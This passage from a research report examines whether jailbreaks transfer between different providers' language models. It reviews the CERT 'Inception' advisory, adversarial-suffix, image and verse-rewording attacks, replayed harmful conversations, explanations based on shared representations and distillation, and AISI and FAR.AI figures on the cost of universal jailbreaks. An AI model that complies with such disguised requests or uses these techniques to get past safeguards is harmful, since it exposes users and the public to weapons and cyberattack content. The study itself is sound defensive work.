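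The way the shop connects the two models matters as well. If its code releases an answer only when neither model refuses the request, an attack has to beat both, which happens 6% of the time rather than the 1% that independence would predict. That is still better than the 10% for one model. But the shop might instead send each refused request to B, hoping to rescue customers from over-refusals. Then an attack needs to beat only one of the models, and the failure rate rises to 14%:

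0.10 + 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.14

If the failures were independent, it would be 19%. Using a second provider in this way makes the assistant easier to jailbreak, whether or not attacks transfer.

Counting providers overstates the shop's protection whether joint failures come from a shared flaw or from some attacks being stronger. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point about systems that combine several companies' models and recommends testing how the models actually fail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result for software, from an experiment by Nogueira and others in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability,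 but by less than half as much as expected.

### The 2025 warning about eight services

On 25 April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, reported two jailbreaks that worked on most of the best-known chatbots. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) credits one to David Kuzsmar and the other to Jacob Liddle. Kuzsmar's, called "Inception", places the request inside layers of fiction. Liddle's starts by asking the model how it should not reply, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary requests.

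The note lists eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. All but Meta AI are also listed for Liddle's jailbreak. According to the note's overview, both jailbreaks work with "almost the exact same syntax" on different models, though its description omits "almost". Both wordings claim transfer, or something very close to it, and the CERT Coordination Center inferred a systemic weakness in popular AI systems. It considered the jailbreaks of low severity on their own, but thought their reach increased the risk.

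The vendors' responses add little information. The CERT Coordination Center notified DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. Its table of vendors records a statement only from DeepSeek and lists the other six as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks. Yet according to the note, various affected vendors provided statements and changed their services. Some may have replied privately.

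DeepSeek appears in both lists of affected services, but the table marks it "Not Affected" by Inception and "Unknown" for Liddle's jailbreak. In its statement, DeepSeek said that the model had made up the internal parameters and system prompt in the example, so no real information had leaked, and that it regarded the case as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. It didn't deny that the model had misbehaved. "Not Affected" therefore probably means that DeepSeek didn't accept the report as a vulnerability, and it is poor evidence that the jailbreak failed.

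Microsoft, which runs Copilot, is missing from the table. The note doesn't name the model Copilot was using. Microsoft has built much of Copilot on OpenAI's models, so the lists may count one company's models twice. In that case, the list of eight services would represent seven model developers, and the list of seven would represent six.

The note also doesn't give success rates, the number of tries, model versions, or results for the same requests without the jailbreak. It is reasonable evidence that similar wording got past several companies' safeguards at least once, but it can't show how often this happened or whether each service would have refused the requests without the jailbreak.

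### Text optimised by computer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported the first well-known measurements of transfer. The researchers used the weights of open models to search automatically for a suffix, a string of text that makes a model more likely to comply when it is added to the end of a harmful request. They ran the search on 25 requests and two sizes of the open-weight model Vicuna, and one run also included two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight model. They then added the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent them to commercial models. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

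| Target model | Plain request | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The plain requests give the base rate, and the increase over it is far too large to dismiss for every model except Claude 2. The last column is less impressive than it looks because it counts a request as answered if any one of the suffixes worked, including a long one made by joining three others. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight answers to each prompt. The columns for single suffixes are a better measure of transfer, and in those every commercial model answered fewer than half of the requests.

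Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search for a suffix, then began to fall as the suffix became fitted to the models used to develop it. A member of Zou's team also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them answered. This shows how little work an attacker may need after transfer fails, but it doesn't add to the evidence for transfer because the rewording was adapted to GPT-3.5.

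Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the results on 13 open models. Their "universal" refers to working on every model, rather than on every kind of request. They report how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers:

change = rate with the suffix − rate without it

and count any negative change as zero. Suffixes developed on the same models that Zou and colleagues had used worked on a few targets, such as MPT-7B-Chat. On the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, the average change was zero. Since negative changes count as zero, no suffix can have raised the rate on those models at all. Suffixes didn't even carry over reliably between the two sizes of Llama 2.

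The models that resisted best had gone through preference optimisation for safety, while those that had learned to refuse only from example answers were much easier to attack. But some suffixes failed to transfer simply because they were weak to begin with. Suffixes developed on the larger Llama 2 model raised the rate on that same model by only 4 percentage points on average.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, and they warn that OpenAI may have patched its models in the meantime. They argue that the search rarely finds a suffix that works on most other models, not that no such suffix exists. The journal version has a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). The two sets of results are compatible if transfer is common between some pairs of models and rare between others, and a researcher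 who tests only a few targets can easily get either impression.

### Images that break one model at a time

Many chatbots accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker can alter a picture to make such a model comply with harmful requests. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested such images on more than 40 open models. Every optimised image worked on the model it was made for, across a wide range of requests. Almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same language model or the same image-processing component. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the others.

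All of these models were vulnerable to the same technique, yet the attacks didn't transfer. A report that "every model fell to image attacks" would have been true, but the shop couldn't have used it to determine whether switching models would stop a particular image.

The exceptions involved models that were nearly identical. Schaeffer and colleagues built models from the same starting point and gave some of them extra training data. An image made to attack one model raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while the attacked model scored about 87.5%. More training on the same data also weakened the effect. After two more passes through the data, a later version of the attacked model scored about 40%, not far above the 30% it scored without an attack. To get strong transfer, the researchers had to attack eight models closely related to the target together.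 An outsider would rarely have access to that many close relatives of a commercial model.

Text attacks may transfer better than image attacks because models receive text in a more similar form. Models that accept images convert them into representations that their language model can use, and the method varies between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that, in image classifiers, changes to the raw image carried over to other classifiers, while changes to a classifier's internal representations hardly did.

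### The same poems on 25 models

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested identical text on a much wider range of models. They had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from MLCommons as verse, then sent each version once to each of 25 models from nine providers. Three language models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The average attack success rate rose from 8.1% for prose to 43.1% for verse.

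The rate rose for every provider, but by very different amounts. It rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models, from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's and from 8.3% to 46.5% for Meta's. It rose less for OpenAI's models, from 1.8% to 8.7%, and for Anthropic's, from 2.1% to 5.2%. The rate for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was slightly lower with verse than with prose.

The study tests whether the same words work on many models, and the prose versions provide a base rate. It doesn't measure transfer as Cai and colleagues define it, because nobody developed these poems on one model and then tried them on another. Averages by provider can't show whether the models failed on the same poems, so the results for the 20 poems that the researchers wrote by hand are more useful. The most successful of these worked on 84% of the models and the least successful on 24%. Despite the paper's title, no poem worked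 on every model, and GPT-5 nano resisted all 20.

A calculation from the published rates shows that the models tended to fail on the same poems. The average poem worked on 15.5 of the 25 models. If each model had failed at its own rate, independently of the others, the number of models a poem worked on would have had a standard deviation of about 1.9. The actual standard deviation was about 4.1. As with the 600 attacks above, this may reflect differences between the poems rather than a flaw the models share. The poems made different requests, and those about hacking generally worked on more models than those about psychological abuse or chemical weapons.

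The judges also counted any willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so some of the successes may have been useless to an attacker. One model wrote all 1,200 converted poems in a style copied from five of the handmade ones, so the results may reflect that style as much as poetry in general.

### From open-weight models to closed ones in 2026

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues provide some of the clearest recent evidence of strict transfer to commercial models. They took 40 conversations that had received the maximum harm score on gpt-oss-120b and replayed them word for word on five closed models. On GPT-4o mini, 90% of them got a nearly complete harmful answer. The figure was 70% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference between the two Claude models is only one conversation out of 40.

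OpenAI made gpt-oss-120b and two of the targets, so part of this is transfer within one company, but Gemini's result shows that some of it crosses companies. A bigger problem is that the researchers don't report how often the closed models comply when sent the harmful requests directly. When they tested this on four open-weight models, an average of 37.5% of the requests got an equally high score. If GPT-5 would also have answered a fair number of them directly, the conversations contributed less than the 70% figure suggests.

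Transfer also depends on direction. Conversations developed on gpt-oss-120b worked on the smaller gpt-oss-20b 72% of the time, while those developed on the smaller model worked on the larger one 24% of the time. The replayed prompt injections from Gray Swan's contest that beat the most robust model also usually worked on weaker ones. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Conversations from the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 worked on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B 64% of the time, but on gpt-oss-20b only 16% of the time. For the shop, this means that a backup with weaker safety training than the main model will probably be vulnerable to most attacks that work on the main model.

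*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) studies a program that learns by trial and error which known jailbreaks to use. What it learned on smaller models carried over quite well to larger ones in the same family, and sometimes to another provider's models, such as from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Google's Gemma 3. Part of what transfers here is a strategy for choosing jailbreaks.

In November 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues published a broader comparison, *JailBound*. They optimised attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and tested them on models from 13 families. They report non-trivial transfer between models. But their method optimises the numbers that represent a prompt, then turns them back into text for each target, so the targets may not all have received exactly the same words.

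Defenders can also use transfer. Cai and colleagues first run each incoming prompt through very small models and have a classifier check the responses. If a small model gives a harmful response, the large one may well do the same, so the system can block the prompt before the large model runs. This method missed 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than a classifier that checks only the prompt, though the benefit varied greatly. Some of the small models have little or no safety training, so a harmful response from one can be a useful warning even if the prompt didn't bypass any safety training.

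### Claims to beat every model with a secret method

People sometimes say they have a technique that works on every leading model but won't publish it. They may have good reasons. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues shared their full collection of attacks only with the affected providers, and Bisconti and colleagues published a harmless imitation in place of their poems. But both groups published their test conditions and their results for each model, including the failures.

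A bare announcement with a few screenshots shows much less. If the answers are genuine and really harmful, it shows that each of the models named has failed at least once. It can't show that the same text worked on all of them, because the author may have reworked it for each model or used several unrelated attacks. It also doesn't reveal whether the models would have answered the plain requests, or how many attempts went unreported. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time on each of eight models, and its author tries it 100 times on each. As in the earlier example of independent tries, the chance of at least one success on a given model is about 87%, so the chance of at least one on all eight is

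0.87⁸ ≈ 0.33

An attack that nearly always fails therefore has about a one in three chance of producing a screenshot from every model.

The author could support the claim without publishing the method by giving the exact text to an independent tester. The tester would choose new requests that all the providers forbid and send each one to every model the same number of times with and without the text. The tester could then publish how often each model complied and keep the text private. If the text raised the compliance rate on every model, that would establish transfer to the versions tested that day. It wouldn't show that the text works on future versions, which might refuse.

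## Why different providers' models share the same weaknesses

When the same poem gets harmful answers from models made by OpenAI, Google and Meta, the models probably have something in common. The five main candidates are similar internal representations, overlapping pretraining data, similar post-training, distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and the shared aim of making one model both helpful and harmless.

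These explanations overlap. Two models may have similar representations because they learned from the same web pages, or because one learned from the other's answers. Evidence that similar representations help jailbreaks transfer therefore doesn't show how the models became similar. The explanations still make different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
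|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | The more alike two models' representations are, the more often the same text works on both | Attacks carry over just as well between models with very different representations |
| Overlapping pretraining data | Models that learned from the same text share weaknesses, even if their safety training differs | Models that learned from different text share weaknesses just as often |
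| Similar post-training | Models with the same kind of safety training share weaknesses, even if they learned from different text | A different kind of safety training leaves the shared weaknesses in place |
| Distillation | A model becomes open to the attacks that work on the model it learned from | Attacks carry over no better after distillation than before |
| One model that must be helpful and harmless | Every such model falls to some attack, though perhaps not to the same text | A generally useful model withstands every attack |

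### Comparing what two models treat as alike

Angell and colleagues compared two models' representations by looking at which prompts each model represents similarly. They gave both models the same harmless prompts, found each prompt's nearest neighbours among the others in each model, and measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. Comparing the representations number by number would not be useful, because one model may represent a prompt with 2,048 numbers and another with 4,096, and even when the lists are equally long, the hundredth number means different things in each.

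Suppose prompt a asks for a soup recipe, b for a stew recipe, c for a shopping list and d for a restaurant review. One model places b and c nearest to a, while another places c and d nearest. The two sets share one prompt, c, out of three different prompts, so the overlap for a is

|{b, c} ∩ {c, d}| / |{b, c} ∪ {c, d}| = 1/3

The similarity of the two models is the average over all prompts, from 0 for no shared neighbours to 1 for identical ones. Rotating one model's points or doubling the distances between them wouldn't change the result, because each point would keep the same neighbours. The measure also uses no attacks, so it doesn't build in a link between similarity and jailbreak transfer.

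### Transfer between 20 open-weight models

Angell and colleagues tested 20 models from three families, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. Each model could be the source of an attack on any of the other 19, which gives 380 ordered pairs. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each resulting prompt from every model, about two million in all. Repeating each prompt was worthwhile because, for nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

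A jailbreak's strength on the source model (its average score there) and the similarity between the source and target models both predicted whether it would transfer. Among these models, highly similar pairs never showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

The link with strength doesn't require a shared flaw, because some attacks may work better than others on every model. The link with similarity has several possible causes. Of the 380 pairs, 114 joined two models from the same family, which have the same developer, similar representations, and probably much of the same training data and safety training. Transfer is also often more successful in one direction than the other. In the 2026 replays of invented conversations, those developed on gpt-oss-120b worked on gpt-oss-20b three times as often as the reverse. Similarity can't explain this difference because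 it is the same in both directions, so the target's own safety training must matter too.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the version of the study listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that attacks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than attacks that use ciphers. Its explanation is that persona attacks exploit representations of ordinary language, which models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since a cipher works only on a model that can read it and some of the models were very small.

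### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by using distillation to change how similar models were. In each of three pairs, they trained a "student" model from one family on the answers of a "teacher" from another, using only harmless requests. They also trained the student on refusals it had generated itself, to preserve its safety training.

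Distilling a Gemma 2 model into a Qwen 2.5 model raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since few pairs in the main comparison scored above 0.5. Jailbreaks also transferred better from student to teacher. Existing jailbreaks that were strong on the student after distillation worked on the teacher more often than those that had been strong on the student before. New attacks also worked better on the teacher if they were developed against the distilled student.

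This is causal evidence because the researchers changed only the student. In the main comparison, a similar pair might also share a developer or a dataset. Here, each pair's developers and pretraining stayed the same throughout the experiment. The teacher never provided an answer to a harmful request, so the student can't have copied its response to one. Learning how the teacher answers harmless questions was apparently enough to make the student a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses.

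Part of the increase may also have occurred because practising refusals made the student harder to attack, so that only the strongest jailbreaks still worked well on it. Suppose 100 attacks originally work well on the student and 40 of them also work on the teacher. If the student then resists the weaker half, and 30 of the remaining 50 work on the teacher, transfer rises from 40% to 60% without the models gaining any new shared weakness. A comparison student, trained on the same refusals but on harmless answers from an unrelated source, would show how much this matters.

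Distillation changes the student model's representations, but it also passes on the teacher's wording and habits. The similarity between the two models' representations rose early in training and then levelled off, and jailbreak transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on all of them. That is plausible, but it means the experiment is stronger evidence that distillation affects transfer than that representations produce the effect.

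The experiment covered only three pairs, with one training run each. Distilling one Llama 3 model into a smaller one hardly changed their similarity, probably because the two were already about as alike as the smaller model's capacity allowed. The study used only open models with at most 70 billion weights. The results may not hold for the leading commercial models, which have had much more safety training.

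### Do models grow more alike as they improve?

Meta, Google and Alibaba train their models separately, so it isn't obvious why their representations should be similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they are trained on different data or for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph and a written description of a kettle are both shadows of the same kettle, and a good enough model of either would have to represent the kettle. If the hypothesis is right, shared weaknesses could be hard to avoid, and more capable models might share more of them.

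The main evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. An image model processed the images and a language model processed the captions, and the researchers compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. The overlap was greater for better language models. The researchers divided the number of shared neighbours by the number taken from each model, so the soup example would score 1/2 instead of 1/3. Their scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those of Angell and colleagues. They had first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), a stricter measure that compares the relations among all the items at once, but it showed only a very weak trend.

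Larger models can also look more alike by chance, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out. Measures such as CKA give even unrelated models a positive score, which grows with the number of values in each representation. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 20 layers each offer 400 chances of a lucky match, and two with 80 layers offer 6,400. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, to find a threshold that chance rarely exceeds. They then calculated

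calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

and counted anything below the threshold as zero. An observed score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures of the whole space but remained for neighbour overlap. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, without agreeing on the distances. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

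Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) extended the comparison to about a million items and found that the link with language ability weakened as the collection grew. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the low overlap in large collections to using a fixed number of neighbours. The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items are roughly the closest 1%, while the ten nearest among a million are the closest 0.001%, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several of the paper's tests.

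Shi and colleagues also question the correction for chance. In one family of language models, it changed the trend between size and CKA similarity from 0.68 to −0.85, and they show that correcting the best match across many layers can cause such a reversal. They consider it an open question whether whole spaces converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly agree on a network of short links that connects all the items, though they agree much less on the lengths of the links. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the links two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this network adds little to the earlier evidence.

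Neighbour overlap, the kind of similarity Angell and colleagues measured, has held up best, but none of these tests involved refusals. Two models can both place a request for a poisonous gas near other dangerous requests and still respond differently, because a model can encode a request as harmful and then answer it. Convergence may help explain why many models understand the same disguised request, but it doesn't explain why their safety training fails on it.

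The prediction that more capable models share more weaknesses is also hard to test. The replayed conversations worked much less often on Claude Opus 4.7 than on the far less capable GPT-4o mini, but better safety training could be hiding a growing similarity between models.

### Same behaviour, different representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers a different account, in which text attacks transfer because models behave alike, whether or not they have similar representations. It considers a simple model that turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and then combines the numbers using a set of weights w:

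f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second model could scramble the representation in a reversible way and adjust its weights to undo the scrambling. It would give the same output as the first for every input, so any text that defeats one would defeat the other. An attack that directly alters the first model's internal numbers would transfer only by luck. If the scrambling is a random rotation of 4,096 numbers, typically less than 2% of the attack's effect carries over, and that part is as likely to work against the attack as for it.

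Real models behaved roughly as this account predicts. Attacks on the internal representations of eight language models almost never worked on other models with representations of the same size. The researchers also developed text attacks on pairs of models that accept images and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and seemed higher on models built around the same language model as the original targets.

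This could explain why attacks transferred strongly between some dissimilar models in the study of 380 pairs. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A rotation leaves every point's neighbours unchanged, so Angell and colleagues' measure would give the original model and its rotated copy a perfect score of 1. Only scrambling that stretches the space unevenly would produce models that behave identically but score as dissimilar. The later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, gives representations more importance, calling geometric alignment the deciding mechanism, but still holds that text attacks transfer readily because text enters every model in a shared form.

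Researchers could distinguish between the two accounts by finding models that give similar answers to harmless prompts but have different neighbours. If jailbreaks transfer just as well between these models as they do between models with similar neighbours, shared behaviour is the better explanation.

### Shared mistakes and shared data

Models from different companies also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although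 the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

After accounting for accuracy, two models from the same developer agreed only about two percentage points more often than two from different developers. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed an estimated 13 points more often than two average models. This fits the idea that capable models converge. But the most accurate models mainly miss questions that have one very tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key, and any good model would tend to miss those in the same way. Jo and colleagues used the same set of questions in their reanalysis, so they can't tell whether the models share flaws or the questions just differ in difficulty.

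Similarity on one task can predict shared mistakes on another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares 38 models by how well their answers to open-ended prompts compress together, since texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed as one file. On all ten sets of test questions, pairs whose open-ended answers had less in common chose the same wrong answer less often, even after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Like Angell and colleagues' study, this suggests that harmless behaviour gives some indication of where two models will fail together.

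Exam mistakes are only indirect evidence about safety training, but *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports on harmful answers themselves. Of 6,000 prompts, 509 got a harmful answer from at least one of seven models, but only 18 got one from all seven. Another 43 got harmful answers from all three Gemma models and from no other family. Because no other family failed on those 43, the Gemma models must share something the others lack, which could be their data, their post-training or Google's policies. The 18 are better candidates for a weakness shared across companies, though their harm may just be hard to recognise.

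Models from different providers may share weaknesses because their pretraining data overlaps, as every developer draws on the public web. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four families on the features of 300 writing systems. The models differed in accuracy but tended to make errors in the same direction on the same features. The study attributes this to shared web text, but it did not vary that text, so similar post-training could also have contributed.

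*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It lists shared data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. Part of the correlation would arise even between forecasters with nothing in common, because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are too low by 70 percentage points.

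For jailbreaks, shared pretraining data more plausibly explains what models can do than what they refuse. Models trained on the same novels, forums and programming manuals can all follow a request disguised as fiction or code. If none of their developers covered that disguise in safety training, the models may all comply.

### Models that learn from one another's answers

Distillation between companies is a more specific route to shared weaknesses. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes developed on the open-weight model Vicuna also worked on OpenAI's models, and suggested that this may be because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Distillation can't be the only route, because in their tests the suffixes worked nearly as often on Google's PaLM 2, whose answers were not used to train Vicuna, as on GPT-3.5.

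Distillation has since become the subject of a political dispute. According to a joint advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) of the state-run newspaper Global Times reported that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States.

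The advisory's summary discusses only copied abilities, but if its account is accurate, Angell and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to expect copied weaknesses too. A company that collects only useful, harmless answers could still make its model more vulnerable to attacks that work on the original. Transfer from the copy to the original matters more to the original's provider, because an attacker could develop jailbreaks on the copy, where the provider can't see the failed attempts. But these campaigns can't have started the problem, because researchers had already documented jailbreaks transferring between companies' models in 2023.

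If distillation were the main cause, attacks should carry over best between a model and the one it learned from. One comparison doesn't fit this well. The replayed conversations from Alibaba's Qwen3 worked four times as often on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, although the advisory lists OpenAI's models among those distilled and doesn't mention Meta's. This is weak evidence, because gpt-oss-20b may have better safety training, and nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen3 learned from.

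This makes it harder for the online shop to choose a backup model, because models from companies in different countries may be more closely related than they appear.

### Similar safety training and a shared aim

Developers also make similar choices after pretraining. Qi and colleagues found that safety training was shallow in both Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, mainly affecting the opening words of a response. The presence of the same weakness in two companies' models suggests that the training method causes it. An attack that gets past the opening words could then work on both models, even if they were trained on quite different text.

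How well attacks transfer between models also seems to depend on the safety training method. In tests by Meade and colleagues, models trained for safety with preference optimisation best resisted adversarial suffixes developed on other models. But the models also differed in other ways, and resisting these suffixes doesn't show that a model has different weaknesses.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes shared forecasting errors to preference optimisation. In one experiment, ten copies of the same model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. This result alone doesn't establish the cause, because copies of one model also share their pretraining.

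Every provider aims to make one model both helpful and harmless, and every provider faces the conflict between objectives that Wei and colleagues described. A provider can shift the balance, but this usually causes other problems, such as the over-refusals in *CHASE*.

This conflict could explain why every provider's models have been jailbroken, but it doesn't explain why the same words work on several models. Each model could resolve the conflict differently and fail on different text. The image attacks that Schaeffer and colleagues studied fit that pattern, since they worked on every model they were made for but rarely on another. For the same text to work on several models, the models must have something more specific in common, such as similar representations, similar behaviour or the same gaps in their safety data.

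An experiment with small models could separate the effects of pretraining data and safety training. Researchers would pretrain two models on different text, then train one copy of each with one safety method and a second copy with another. They would develop attacks on each of the four resulting models and try them on the other three. If attacks carried over mainly between models with the same pretraining, shared data would be the likelier cause. If they carried over mainly between models with the same safety training, developers could reduce shared weaknesses by using more varied methods. If each model was vulnerable to attacks that failed on the other three, the shared aim would remain a plausible cause, and varied training would stop attacks from spreading but would not make any single model safe.

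## How far newer models and external safeguards have reduced the problem

Since 2023, providers have changed their safety training and built external safeguards around their models, and the best-defended models are now far harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 was then. Skilled testers who can adapt their attacks over several hours have kept finding ways through. The weakness therefore remains, but its severity now depends heavily on the provider, the subject of the request and whether the provider still controls the model.

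### From minutes to hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the experts had to invent a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

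By then AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards, so these jailbreaks did not cause the large loss of ability that Nikolić and colleagues measured for some others.

Progress has been much smaller in most subjects than in biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies described one model that took the team about five hours to break on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. The latest models from different providers took between 30 minutes and five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure. A team that has attacked models for two years works faster than most criminals could, but once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the search, at least until the provider fixes it.

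Models' resistance to attack is only weakly related to how capable they are. AISI compared models' scores on a graduate-level science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and differences in ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the improvement in resistance to the money and effort that some companies have spent on defences. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker system monitoring it can't read, a mismatch like the one Wei and colleagues found in safety training.

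### The cost of finding an attack

The research non-profit FAR.AI measures the same thing in dollars. In July 2026, its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models with 1,500 attacks assembled from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined components at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. The 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 in each of the five domains.

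Sending every attack with every request to every model would have required more than two million conversations, so Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. They dropped an attack for a given model and domain unless it worked on at least half. The remaining attacks had to work on at least half of 24 new requests before they were tried on all 72 in the domain. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75%).

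| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random attacks worked on Grok 4.5, which is why finding a working one cost so little. The dollar figures cover a search with FAR.AI's own tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that they are not market prices. Someone with the tester's experience would spend much less, since more than three quarters of the expert attacks worked on Grok 4.5 and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

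The zeros are harder to interpret. If 0.3% of possible random attacks worked on a model, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so about 300,000 of them could work on Claude Fable 5 even though none in the sample did. The result does show that someone trying combinations at random will probably need a great many attempts, which the provider may notice.

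The judge also counted an attack as successful only if three automatic checks agreed that the answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. Measured against human labels on 600 responses, the checks wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of the requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and the two strongest models may have had jailbreaks that fell just short of the threshold.

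Newer versions were not always safer. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly as its predecessor or worse in the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models that withstood the attacks, had no universal jailbreaks either. This fits AISI's view that results depend on how much a company invests in its defences.

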